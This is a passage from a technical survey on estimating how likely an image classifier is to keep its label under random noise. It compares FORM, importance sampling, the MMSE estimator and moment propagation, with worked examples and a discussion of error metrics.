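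The same formula predicts how coarsely one can store an image before its label changes. Rounding pixel values to a few levels acts roughly like uniform noise of up to half a step. For VGG-19, which has about 150,000 input values, the formula allows a step 315 times as large as the biggest pixel change in the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If that pixel change is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, the step is 31.5, which leaves about eight levels, or three bits. Franceschi and colleagues tested the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet images and found it a good approximation, with most images keeping their label at around three bits. They chose the levels to suit each image and dithered the result, so the rounding did not exactly match the uniform noise in the formula.

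When Gaussian noise is stronger in some directions than others, a flat boundary gives a failure probability of Φ(−r/s), where s is the standard deviation of the noise along the margin's gradient at the nearest failure. Franceschi and colleagues tested such noise on 30,000 ImageNet images by adding it only to nearly white pixels. They predicted that the noise length at which 15% of copies fail would be between half and twice r√d. Most of the averages they plotted were roughly within this wide range, but the length could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. White pixels are often in the background, so the network may depend on them less than the prediction assumes.

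Ford and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using the noise scale at which the classifier fails 1% of the time to predict the distance to an error. Each point in their plots shows medians for 50 images, so the plots support the assumption of a flat boundary more for typical images than for individual ones. The attack also searched only within a distance of 1.

A median can conceal large errors on individual images, as two examples show. With noise of σ = 0.04, a CIFAR-10 network classified 0.21% of noisy copies of one image as a frog. A targeted attack reached the frog class at a distance of 0.159. If the boundary were flat, that distance would imply a rate of 0.0035%, about 60 times too low. The attack may have missed a closer point that the network classifies as a frog. Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1% rather than 0.21%,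 so either the distance or the measured rate is probably a misprint. If the rate was 2.1%, the estimate is about 600 times too low. For the miniature poodle, the estimate is too high. The attack's distance implies that 0.9% of copies become poodles, nine times the measured share.

Ford and colleagues also drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used an attack to search for the nearest error to each copy. The guarantee for noisy copies sets an upper limit on the median of these distances, which a failing region with one flat boundary reaches. All five networks came close to the limit. This suggests that their failing regions also look roughly flat from a typical noisy copy, although an attack that misses the nearest errors would overestimate the distances and move them towards the limit too.

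### Undercounting when there are several boundaries

FORM counts only the failures beyond one boundary, but an image may have several rival classes nearby, and a network's boundary with a single rival can have many separate faces.

Suppose forty flat boundaries all lie at r = 0.3, in directions at right angles to one another. At σ = 0.1, noise crosses each with probability 0.00135. The movements along perpendicular directions are independent, so the probability of crossing at least one is

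1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.053

FORM would still give 0.00135, which is too low by a factor of 39. If all forty boundaries faced the same way, they would coincide and 0.00135 would be correct. The distances are the same in both cases, so a better estimate also needs the angles between the boundaries.

Boundaries that are somewhat further away can also matter. If one boundary stays at 0.3 and the forty others move to 0.35, the others together contribute about 0.0093 at σ = 0.1, seven times as much as the nearest. At σ = 0.05, they contribute only about 5% as much as the nearest. The nearest boundary dominates when the noise is small enough, but how small depends on the number of other boundaries and their distances.

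### Importance sampling around the nearest failures

The nearest failure can also guide importance sampling, which does not assume a flat boundary. Let a be the perturbation that leads from the image to the nearest failure. Instead of centring the noise on the image, one centres it on the failure, so that about half of the copies fail if the boundary is flat. Each failing copy then counts with a weight that corrects for the shift:

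w(ε) = exp( −a·ε/σ² + r²/(2σ²) )

Here ε is the total perturbation from the clean image, and a·ε is the dot product of the two perturbations. Averaging the weights over all copies, with zero for copies that keep their label, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. For one flat boundary at r = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, this method needs about 340 copies to reach a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs about 74,000.

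The number of pixels does not appear in this calculation. But the failures may lie in several regions, so Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, search for a set of "dominating points". They find the nearest failure, exclude everything beyond a flat boundary through it, and repeat until no failures are left. They then draw the sampling noise from a mixture of Gaussians centred on these points. For networks built from piecewise linear functions, mixed integer programming (an exact search method for problems with yes-or-no choices) can find each point without relying on an attack.

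The same group applied this to an MNIST classifier in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and about 95% test accuracy. The experiment used one correctly classified image and noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there may be many more.

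Bai and colleagues compared importance sampling around 1, 20 and 40 of these points, with 100,000 copies per estimate. Using one point looked as accurate as using 40. The results were visually indistinguishable, and they matched plain sampling with ten million copies wherever plain sampling found enough failures. The confidence intervals were extremely narrow and tended to widen as points were added.

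The narrow intervals are weaker evidence than they appear. Their width depends on the variance among the sampled copies, but Bai and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, the true variance of the one-point estimator can be very large relative to the squared failure probability. Most of this variance comes from copies that land in a neglected region and receive a very large weight. If the sample contains no such copies, the interval can be narrow even though the true variance is large.

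In a one-dimensional example, noise with σ = 0.1 causes a failure when it exceeds 0.3 in either direction, so the failure probability is 0.0027. If the samples are centred on the failure to the right, only about one in a billion reaches the failures on the left, so a run of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. The run then gives an estimate of about 0.00135 with a 95% interval of roughly ±1%, although the true value is twice as high.

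Perpendicular regions cause a more visible problem, because repeated runs disagree. With the forty boundaries above, a sample of 100,000 copies centred on one boundary would contain about 5,000 failures beyond the others. The weights of these failures should average 1, but their median is only 0.011, so a few very large weights determine the result.

The match with plain sampling is good evidence that neither problem affected the MNIST experiment at the larger noise scales. There was no such check for the rarest failures. Agreement between the estimates from 1, 20 and 40 points is only partly independent evidence, because the larger sets contain the points of the smaller ones and all of them may omit the same regions.

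Bai and colleagues explain theoretically why one point can be enough. If one region is strictly nearer than the rest and the number of dominating points is finite, the other regions' share of the failures approaches zero as σ falls. A moderate sample will then almost always give an estimate close to the true value, even though the estimator's theoretical variance is large. They also construct confidence intervals that remain valid in this limit. For 95% confidence, one of these uses 2.96 standard errors plus a small correction instead of the usual 1.96. The limiting result does not establish how small σ must be for a particular network, and they recommend the usual variance-based criteria as safer when all the dominating points can be found.

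An exact search that takes a week is too slow for routine testing. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find where to sample. It compares this method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling distribution in stages. Because of the sampling step, the method does not need a flat boundary. It still needs a successful attack, as Tit and Furon acknowledge. They also state that it cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images.

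Other work by the same group avoids choosing a sampling centre in advance. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a form of splitting to test whether the failure probability is below a critical level. Their later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, adds the network's gradients, which earlier rare-event methods had ignored by treating the classifier as a black box.

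## Estimates that average over the noise

The Taylor estimator relies on the slope of each margin at the clean image, and FORM relies on the nearest failure. Most noisy copies are far from both points. Two other approaches use the network's behaviour over the whole distribution of noisy copies. The MMSE estimator averages margins and gradients over a sample of copies, while moment propagation calculates how the noise spreads through the network layer by layer, without sampling.

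### The best straight line under noise

For a linear classifier, p has an exact formula. Adding noise ε changes the margin over class i by u_i·ε, where u_i is the margin's gradient. This change is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖u_i‖, so the clean margin, counted in standard deviations, is

z_i = g_i(x) / (σ‖u_i‖)

With two classes, p = Φ(z), but with more classes, every margin has to stay positive at once, and the same noise moves them all. The correlation between the changes in two margins is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The stability probability p is then the multivariate normal CDF at the values z_i, the probability that Gaussian variables with these correlations all stay below their z_i. If two rival classes both have z = 1, p is Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 when the gradients point the same way and Φ(1)² ≈ 0.708 when they are at right angles.

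For a deep network, the Taylor estimator puts the margins and gradients at the clean image into this formula. The MMSE estimator of Han and colleagues keeps the formula but uses a different straight line for each margin, with the intercept c and slope v that minimize the mean squared error over the noise:

E[ (g_i(x + ε) − c − v·ε)² ]

Here E is the average over all noise draws. Setting the derivatives with respect to c and v to zero gives

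c = E[ g_i(x + ε) ]

v = E[ g_i(x + ε) ε ] / σ²

The intercept is the average margin. A result known as Stein's lemma turns the slope into an average as well:

E[ g_i(x + ε) ε ] / σ² = E[ ∇g_i(x + ε) ]

The proof uses integration by parts. The derivative of the Gaussian density is the density times −ε/σ², so this step replaces the factor ε/σ² with a derivative of the margin. The best slope is therefore the average gradient over noisy copies. In practice, one averages margins and gradients over N copies and puts the two averages into the normal CDF.

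Stein's lemma makes the method practical in high dimensions because it allows the slope of a margin to be estimated from gradients instead of the products g_i(x + ε)ε/σ². Suppose a CIFAR-10 margin has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1, its average gradient has length 10, and σ = 0.1. Averaging the products over 10,000 noisy copies would still leave a random error of length about 10, as large as the slope. A gradient computed by backpropagation contains the slope in all 3,072 directions at once and usually varies far less from copy to copy.

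The smallest squared error does not guarantee the best estimate of p, because squared error treats an error of 0.5 the same whether the margin is 10 or 0.1. An error of that size could change the label only where the margin is 0.1.

### SmoothGrad and randomized smoothing

Researchers already used average gradients to explain what a network responds to. A gradient measures how strongly each pixel affects a logit, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image to show these effects more clearly. Han and colleagues took the idea for their estimator from earlier work that described SmoothGrad as the linear fit with the smallest mean squared error. SmoothGrad usually explains one logit, while the slope in the MMSE estimator is the predicted class's average gradient minus a rival class's.

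The MMSE estimator is also closely related to randomized smoothing. Averaging a network's logits over noisy copies of each image defines a second, smoothed network. The smoothed network's margin is the MMSE intercept, and the gradient of that margin is the MMSE slope, so the MMSE estimator is the Taylor estimator applied to the smoothed network.

The usual form of randomized smoothing averages votes instead of logits, and the two can give different results. If ten copies have a margin of −1 and one has a margin of 10, the average margin is zero, but the vote is ten to one against the original label. The MMSE estimator therefore also needs the slope, which helps describe how widely the margins spread around their average.

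Han and colleagues point out that their formulas also estimate the smoothed classifier's class probabilities. But the formulas could not support a guarantee because they give no lower confidence limit.

### How slight curvature adds up

Take a two-class network and an image with 3,072 pixel values, and suppose the margin near the image is

g(x + ε) = 1 + u·ε + 0.02‖ε‖²

The Taylor estimator ignores the last term. The gradient u at the clean image has length 10, and σ = 0.1, so the linear change has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The estimate is therefore Φ(1) = 0.841.

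The curvature looks negligible in any single direction. Moving one pixel by a typical 0.1 adds only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the margin. Even after a move of 0.3 along the gradient, the linear term has changed the margin by 3 and the curved term by 0.0018, so a plot of the margin along that line would look straight. But the noise moves all 3,072 pixels at the same time, and the curved contributions are all positive. On average they add

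0.02 × 3,072 × 0.01 = 0.614

The linear contributions have random signs and largely cancel, while the curved ones add up to a total that hardly varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. In effect, the noise raises the margin by a constant 0.614, so the true stability probability is very close to Φ(1.614) = 0.947. The failure probability is about 0.053, a third of the Taylor estimate of 0.159.

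The MMSE estimator gets this right. The average margin is 1.614, and the average gradient is still u, because the curved term adds 0.04ε to the gradient, which averages to zero. Putting both into the formula gives 0.947. Han and colleagues explain in a footnote that, in high dimensions, the noise generally has an almost constant length, so a margin that curves equally in every direction behaves like a linear one. If the curvature is very uneven, the averages can be less accurate.

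FORM makes the same error as the Taylor estimator here. The failing region is a ball with a radius of about 250, and its surface is 0.1 from the image, so treating the boundary as flat again gives a failure estimate of 0.159. Noise moves a copy about 5.5, mostly sideways, and the ball's surface curves away by about 0.061 over that distance. The noise must therefore move a typical copy about 0.161 toward the ball, or 1.61 standard deviations, to make it fail. The standard SORM formula lowers the failure estimate to 0.086, still well above 0.053.

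If the sign of the curved term were negative, the noise would lower the margin instead. The true stability probability would be 0.650, while the Taylor estimate would stay at 0.841. The slope at the clean image does not indicate which case applies.

### The cost of using few copies

An average of N gradients is still partly random. Write each gradient as the true average v plus a random component whose mean is zero and whose mean squared length is s². The random components shrink in the average but do not disappear, and they add to its squared length:

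E[ ‖average gradient‖² ] = ‖v‖² + s²/N

The estimated slope is therefore too long on average, even though each of its entries is correct on average. A longer slope makes z smaller, so the estimate moves towards one half. For example, suppose the average margin is 1.614, as above, but the gradients at individual copies have random components of length 20, twice the length of v. The table assumes the average margin is exact.

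| Copies averaged | Typical length of the average gradient | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 0.914 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 0.940 |
| 500 | 10.04 | 0.946 |
| No limit | 10 | 0.947 |

With several rival classes, the pull is towards a value below one half. If there are ten classes and every pair of margins has a correlation of 0.5, that value is one tenth, the probability of picking the original label at random.

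Averaging the dot products of gradients over all pairs of different copies removes the bias from the squared length. Each dot product averages to ‖v‖² because the two copies' random components are independent. The same approach works for the products of different margins' gradients that determine the correlations.

The average margin also has a random error, which can be larger than the bias. Even if the network is linear, the margin varies between copies with a standard deviation of σ‖u‖, so an average over N copies has a standard error of 1/√N in z, or 0.45 for five copies. In the curvature example, an error of that size would move the estimate from 0.947 to 0.88 or 0.98. At a true p of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, compared with 0.22 for counting labels on five copies.

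Han and colleagues report that the MMSE estimator converges after about 5 to 10 copies. This can be true of an average over many images, whose random errors cancel, or of images so stable that a moderate error in z hardly changes p. It cannot be true of a single image near a boundary if the copies are independent, as they are in the published definition. Han and colleagues used 500 copies to test accuracy, which reduces the standard error at p = 0.5 to about 0.018, but five to measure speed. They do not discuss the bias.

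Using each noise vector twice, once as ε and once as −ε, removes most of the error in the average margin because the linear changes cancel exactly. In the curvature example, a single pair would give the average margin to within about 0.016, while two independent copies would leave a standard error of 0.7. One can also subtract the linear part, using the estimated slope and the known noise vectors.

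### Following the noise through the layers

Moment propagation starts from the mean and covariance of the noisy image and calculates the mean and covariance of the values in each layer, up to the logits. It requires no noisy copies of the image.

Most networks alternate between linear steps, which mix values from the previous layer, and activation functions, which change each value separately. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. If the value y that enters a ReLU is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the output has

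mean = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

mean square = (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean.

A unit with m = −1 and s = 1 outputs zero for the clean image, and its slope there is also zero, so its output stays at zero in a linear approximation. But noise turns the unit on in 16% of draws, and its output over all draws has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Small shifts like this in thousands of units can affect a margin as much as the curvature does in the example above.

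For a whole network, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set the mean to the clean image and the covariance to σ² for each pixel value, with no correlation between pixels.
2. Apply the layer's linear step. With weights W and offsets b, the mean μ becomes Wμ + b and the covariance Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Convolutions are linear, so this includes them.
3. Treat the results as jointly Gaussian.
4. Calculate the means, variances and covariances after the activation function.
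5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer until the last linear step produces the logits.

The second step is exact for any distribution. The Gaussian assumption in the third step holds exactly in the first layer, because linear combinations of Gaussian noise are Gaussian. After a ReLU the values are no longer Gaussian, since many are exactly zero. The usual justification for keeping the assumption is that each value in the next layer is a weighted sum of many others, and such sums are often close to Gaussian. This argument is loose, particularly if a few terms dominate the sum or the terms are strongly correlated.

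Covariances are harder to calculate than means and variances, and some methods set them to zero. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example of how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a layer contains m copies of the same Gaussian value, with standard deviation 1, and the network averages them. The average also has a standard deviation of 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent gives 1/√m, which is ten times too small for 100 copies.

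Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived the covariance after the activation function as an infinite series in the correlation between the two inputs. For a pair of ReLU units, the first term is

Cov(y₁, y₂) × Φ(m₁/s₁) × Φ(m₂/s₂)

The first term is the covariance before the ReLUs multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. Later terms correct for the tendency of correlated units to be on together. For two units with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, the first term gives 0.125, while the exact covariance after the ReLUs is 0.145.

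Wright and colleagues compared the series with numerical integration for this correlation and standard deviation, over input means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. A 2019 approximation by Wu and colleagues had a largest error of 0.116. Two papers from 2026 replace the series for ReLU units with closed formulas that contain the normal CDF for two correlated variables.

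### Tests of the means and variances

In 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derived formulas for the mean and variance of the output of a small network with one ReLU layer between two linear steps. To apply them to a deeper network, they approximated everything before and after one chosen ReLU layer as linear. The formula for the mean was exact for the small network, but the one for the variance assumed an input with mean zero and no offsets before the ReLU, an assumption that images do not satisfy.

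Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed the assumption and tested both variance formulas on LeNet with the MNIST test set. The reference values came from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The noise had a random covariance, with an average variance of σ² per pixel. The error measure was the absolute difference between the calculated and sampled values, divided by the average of their sizes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over the ten logits.

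| Noise scale σ | Error in the mean | Error in the variance, 2018 formula | Error in the variance, 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.203 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.153 |

The errors in the mean grow with the noise, as expected, because the method allows only one layer to shift the average. The measure also exaggerates errors for logits close to zero, which may explain why the errors in the mean vary so much between images. The 2020 variance formula is better at every noise scale, but surprisingly inaccurate at the smallest. Sampling error in the reference would contribute only about 0.01, so a likelier cause is that Alfadly and colleagues cut an infinite series to five terms. At σ = 0.001, the variance is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either can cause a large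 relative error in the variance.

They also tried to save computation by linearizing LeNet around a limited set of images and using the linearization from the nearest one for each test image. With 250 images and σ = 0.01, the error in the mean rose from 0.023 to 0.525, and that of the newer variance formula from 0.025 to 0.210. Evidently, a linear approximation made at one image is inaccurate at another, even when both are handwritten digits.

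Wright and colleagues tested full layer-by-layer propagation against 75,000 noisy copies. They repeated each experiment 200 times and divided the sampled mean or variance by the calculated one, so a ratio of 1 means agreement. Their image classifier was a convolutional network for MNIST based on LeNet. They replaced its pooling layers, which summarize neighbouring values, with convolutions that their method could handle.

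Across the ten logits, the average ratio was between 0.999 and 1.001 for the mean and between 1.001 and 1.009 for the variance. The variance ratios had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 between experiments. Sampling error in the reference alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.005, which explains much of this spread. The 2018 method gave average variance ratios between 1.38 and 1.73 on the same network, so it missed roughly 30% to 40% of the sampled variance.

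The other networks in their tests had random weights and four or eight layers, and each produced a single number. The average variance ratios for full propagation were between 1.007 and 1.016, so the calculated variances were slightly too small throughout. However, a 1% error in a margin's variance would hardly affect p. If the margin is two standard deviations above zero, p would change by about 0.0005.

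The formulas for a single hidden layer allow a stricter test, because they should agree with sampling exactly. In Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, the test network has two inputs and 12 ReLU units and predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The error measure is the root mean square difference over 40 test points. It fell from 0.0022 with 1,000 samples to 0.000068 with a million for the mean, and from 0.00031 to 0.00001 for the variance. (The text puts both final errors below 0.00001, which does not match its table.)

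The errors fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, as sampling error does. If the formulas were wrong by a fixed amount, the errors would have stopped shrinking at that amount. This is convincing evidence for the single-layer formulas. The comparison does not test the Gaussian assumption in deeper layers, since a network with one hidden layer does not need it.

### Comparison with linearization

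Kuang and Lin extended exact moment matching to residual layers, which have shortcuts like those in ResNet-18. Their formulas cover the ReLU, the GeLU (a smooth function similar to the ReLU) and three other activation functions. The formulas are exact for one layer with Gaussian input, but applying them to a deep network still requires assuming that the values passed between layers are Gaussian.

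The tests used 36 networks, none of them image classifiers, at three levels of input noise each, for a total of 108 cases. The networks had three inputs, one output and either five hidden layers of 400 units or 20 of 100. Some had random weights, and others were fitted to ten random data points. The reference for each case was 20 runs of 65,536 samples, spread more evenly than independent draws.

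Kuang and Lin mainly measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They calculated it between two Gaussians, one with the sampled mean and variance and one with the estimated values. At the highest noise level (input variance 100), the median divergence was 340 times larger for linearization than for moment matching. At the lowest (input variance 0.01), moment matching was more accurate in all 32 networks for which linearization gave a finite result. The other four were probably networks of step functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so linearization predicts no variation in the output.

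The factor of 340 makes the improvement look larger than it would on a more familiar scale, because KL divergence grows with the square of an error in the mean. If the whole difference were in the mean, linearization's error would be about 18 times the other method's. An input variance of 100 is also extreme for an image, whose pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 or have a standard deviation of about one after normalization.

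Their theory applies to small noise. Halving σ should reduce the error of linearization by a factor of about four and that of moment matching by a factor of about 16. Linearization improves more slowly because it misses the change in the mean that curvature causes. The error is the largest difference between the averages of any suitably smooth function under the true and approximate distributions. On a deep network of sine functions with three inputs, the divergence between the two distributions fell at the predicted rates. The proof requires activation functions with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order, which excludes the ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

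Kuang and Lin also compared their exact formulas with the series of Wright and colleagues on 11 regression datasets. They used networks with one hidden layer and uncertain weights, and checked both methods against a million draws of the weights. On the two datasets they highlight, the series became more accurate as the number of terms rose from one to five, but the exact formulas remained more accurate. The result supports the covariance formulas, though noise in the weights is a different problem from noise in an image.

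Among these tests, only those on the MNIST networks used image classifiers. Vision transformers pose an additional problem because their attention layers use softmax, and Kuang and Lin list exact moment matching through a softmax as unsolved. A softmax after the logits doesn't cause this problem, since the predicted class depends only on the logits.

### From logit moments to a stability probability

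All these tests compare estimated means and variances, or the estimated distribution of a single output, with results from sampling. None compares an estimate of p with a count of unchanged labels. That would be a harder test because p also depends on how the logits vary together.

The average margin over a rival class is the difference between the average logits. Its variance is

Var(g_i) = Var(f_t) + Var(f_i) − 2 Cov(f_t, f_i)

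Suppose two logits average 5 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the margin has a standard deviation of 1.41, and p is 0.921. If their correlation is 0.8, the margin's standard deviation falls to 0.63, and p rises to 0.9992. The failure probability falls by a factor of about 100, although each logit's mean and variance are unchanged. A method could therefore pass every test on single logits and still estimate p poorly.

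For several rival classes, one divides each average margin by its standard deviation and evaluates the multivariate normal CDF at the results, using the correlations between the margins. Kuang and Lin suggest taking one rival at a time and calculating the probability that its logit exceeds that of the correct class. Adding these probabilities can overstate the probability of failure, because several rivals can have higher logits than the original class on the same noisy copy. If three rivals each have a 0.02 probability of exceeding the original class, the failure probability can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06.

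The total variance of a margin is the variance of its best straight-line fit, σ²‖v‖², plus the variance of the deviations from that line. The MMSE estimator uses only the first part in the CDF, whereas the variance used in moment propagation is meant to include both. In the curvature example the second part is only 0.00025, so both methods give 0.947. In a network where the deviations are large, the MMSE estimator could greatly underestimate the margin's variance.

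Even exact means and variances do not guarantee a correct probability. Kuang and Lin construct a network in which a hidden value is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only if the value exceeds 3, which never happens. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, both 1, and that Gaussian exceeds 3 in 2.3% of draws. If switching on this unit changed the label, the estimated failure probability would be 0.023 instead of zero. Such errors are most serious for very stable images, because their failure probability depends on the far tail of the margin's distribution.

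## How the error of an estimate is measured

Suppose an image has a stability probability of 0.999 and an estimator gives 0.99. The estimate is only 0.9 percentage points too low, but it implies ten times the true failure rate. Anyone comparing estimators has to choose between these two measures of error, and the choice can change which estimator looks better.

### Errors for a single image

The signed error is the estimate minus the true value, here −0.009, and the absolute error is the same number without its sign, 0.009. Either can be expressed as a number of noisy copies. Of 10,000 copies, about 10 fail and the estimator predicts 100, so it is wrong by 90. It would also be wrong by 90 if p were 0.5 and it gave 0.491, though that estimate would be good enough for almost any purpose.

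Dividing the error by p helps when the noise is strong enough to make p small. An estimate of 0.02 for a true p of 0.01 has an absolute error of 0.01 but a relative error of 100%. For stable images, the division changes almost nothing, because p is close to one. Han and colleagues report absolute and relative differences from the sampled value. If the relative difference is relative to p, as seems likely, both differences would be small even when a small failure probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

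Dividing by the failure probability gives an error of 900% in the example. This measure is sensitive where the others are not, but it limits the error of an underestimate to 100%, while an overestimate can have an error of any size. An estimator that predicts no failures for any image therefore has an error of 100%, one ninth that of an estimator whose predictions are ten times too high.

Measuring the error in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes this imbalance because it treats values near zero and near one alike. In the example, the log-odds fall from 6.91 to 4.60. The difference of 2.31 is almost exactly ln 10, the logarithm of the tenfold overstatement.

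The normal quantile of p is z = Φ⁻¹(p). If the image faces one flat boundary, z is the distance to it in units of σ. An estimator that gives p = 0.99 when the true value is 0.999 puts the boundary at 2.33σ instead of 3.09σ, about 25% too close. This scale suits the Taylor and MMSE estimators because a 25% error in z could come from a margin or slope that is wrong by about that much.

| Measure | True p 0.999, estimate 0.99 | True p 0.5, estimate 0.491 |
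|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Relative to p | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Relative to the failure probability | 900% | 1.8% |
| Log-odds | 2.31 | 0.036 |
| Normal quantile | 0.76 | 0.023 |

The last two scales weight errors differently. For an image with a true p of 0.5, an error of 0.76 on the quantile scale means an estimate of 0.22, while an error of 2.31 on the log-odds scale means an estimate of 0.09. Both scales can also exaggerate differences that don't matter in practice, such as that between a failure probability of one in a billion and one in ten billion.

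Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of zero and one, which is a problem when none of the sampled copies fails and the estimate is therefore zero. People sometimes add half a failure to the count, but then the score for the most stable images depends mainly on that half. When Webb and colleagues examined how the settings of their splitting method affected its accuracy on the car network, they avoided the problem by comparing the method with plain counting only where the failure probability was above 10⁻⁶·⁵. At that limit, their 10¹⁰ samples would contain about 3,000 failures, enough for a relative error below 2%.

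### Ranks and distributions

Rank correlation compares the order of the images by estimate with their order by sampled value, and equals one if the two orders are identical. An estimator that overstates every failure probability tenfold has a perfect rank correlation, so a high rank correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation has a similar weakness, since estimates equal to 0.5 + 0.5p would correlate perfectly with the failure probability p.

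Rank correlation can also be too severe. If most images have a p between 0.9990 and 0.9999, errors of 0.001 will scramble their order, although such errors are harmless for many purposes. The reference also often fails to rank very stable images, because two images with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ will usually both show no failures in 10,000 copies and so tie.

Han and colleagues tested the ranking indirectly. From each class, they took the 25 images with the highest MMSE estimates and the 25 with the lowest, then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. The network classified 92% of the held-out CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 58% when they used the softmax to select the groups. The 58% is 29 of only 50 held-out images, which is consistent with guessing. On CIFAR-100, with 500 held-out images, the network was right for 74% with the MMSE estimates and 55%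 with the softmax.

This is evidence that the MMSE estimator selects images that look different from one another, but we can learn little from it about whether the estimator ranks them in the same order as sampling does. An estimator that ranked images by brightness alone would do very well on this test and could still be useless for estimating p.

Other measures compare the whole distribution of estimates with the distribution of sampled values. The Wasserstein distance, for instance, sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between values in the same position. It suits questions about a group, such as how many images in a class are unstable, but it doesn't account for which value belongs to which image. Suppose two images have true values of 0.999 and 0.99, and the estimator swaps them. The distance is zero, even though one estimated failure probability is ten times too high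 and the other is ten times too low.

### Ratios of means and variances

Work on moment propagation often measures the error in the estimated mean and variance of a network's output instead of the error in p. Wright and colleagues report ratios of sampled to calculated values, with the standard deviation between experiments after the ± sign, so a perfect method would score 1 ± 0.

The standard deviation is essential because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. On a four-layer fully connected network with random weights, the 2018 method of Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem scored 0.999 ± 0.643 for the mean, while full propagation scored 1.000 ± 0.014. The averages are almost identical, but the older method's estimates were often far too high or too low. Some of its spread may come from outputs with a mean close to zero, where a ratio exaggerates small errors. For example, a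 sampled mean of 0.02 and a calculated mean of 0.01 give a ratio of 2, even if the output usually varies by 1.

Averaging ratios also introduces a slight bias. If one variance is half the calculated value and another is double it, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the errors are equal and opposite. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would give zero.

The effect of a wrong variance on the estimate of p depends on the margin's mean. For a Gaussian margin with a correctly estimated mean and a true p of 0.999, a ratio of true to estimated variance of 0.57 gives an estimate of 0.99. A ratio of 1.5, typical of the 2018 method's results for MNIST logits, would make the estimated failure probability about 13 times too low. If the mean margin were zero, the estimate would be exactly 0.5 with either ratio.

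### Averages and the always-stable baseline

Errors in opposite directions can cancel when they are averaged over images. If an estimator is 0.05 too high on half of the images and 0.05 too low on the rest, its mean signed error is zero and its mean absolute error is 0.05. With few copies, the MMSE estimator for two classes tends to be too low for images with p above one half and too high for images with p below it. On a test set with both kinds of image, the average estimate could match the average sampled value even though most individual estimates are wrong.

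A small mean absolute error can also be misleading. Under weak noise, p is close to one for nearly every image, so an estimator that always returns 1 has a small error without using the image. Its mean absolute error is the average failure probability, which for the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* would be 0.024 under uniform noise of radius 0.03 and 0.38 at radius 0.1. An estimator with an error of 0.02 would be barely better than this baseline at the smaller radius but very good at the larger one.

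Han and colleagues saw this effect with the softmax, which does not change with σ. The softmax was high for most images on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so it came close to p at small noise scales by coincidence.

The always-stable baseline can beat a useful estimator. Suppose 990 of 1,000 images have a p of 0.999 and the other ten have a p of 0.6. The estimator gives 0.99 for the stable images and 0.6 for the unstable ones.

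| Images | Mean absolute error, always 1 | Mean absolute error, estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 990 with p = 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 10 with p = 0.6 | 0.400 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The baseline has the lower overall error, even though the estimator finds every unstable image and estimates its p correctly. A report should therefore show the baseline's error next to the estimator's and break the results down by true p, using ranges such as 0.5 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.99 and above 0.99.

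The true p is unknown, so in practice one groups images by the sampled value. Using the same copies for grouping and scoring creates a small bias. An image may land in the most stable group partly because unusually few of its copies happened to fail, so even a perfect estimator will seem too low in that group. Grouping with half of the copies and scoring with the other half avoids this bias.

### Noise in the reference

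The sampled value has its own random error, which makes every estimator look worse than it is. Let e be the estimate and s the value sampled from n copies. If the two are independent, the expected squared difference is

E[ (e − s)² ] = (e − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

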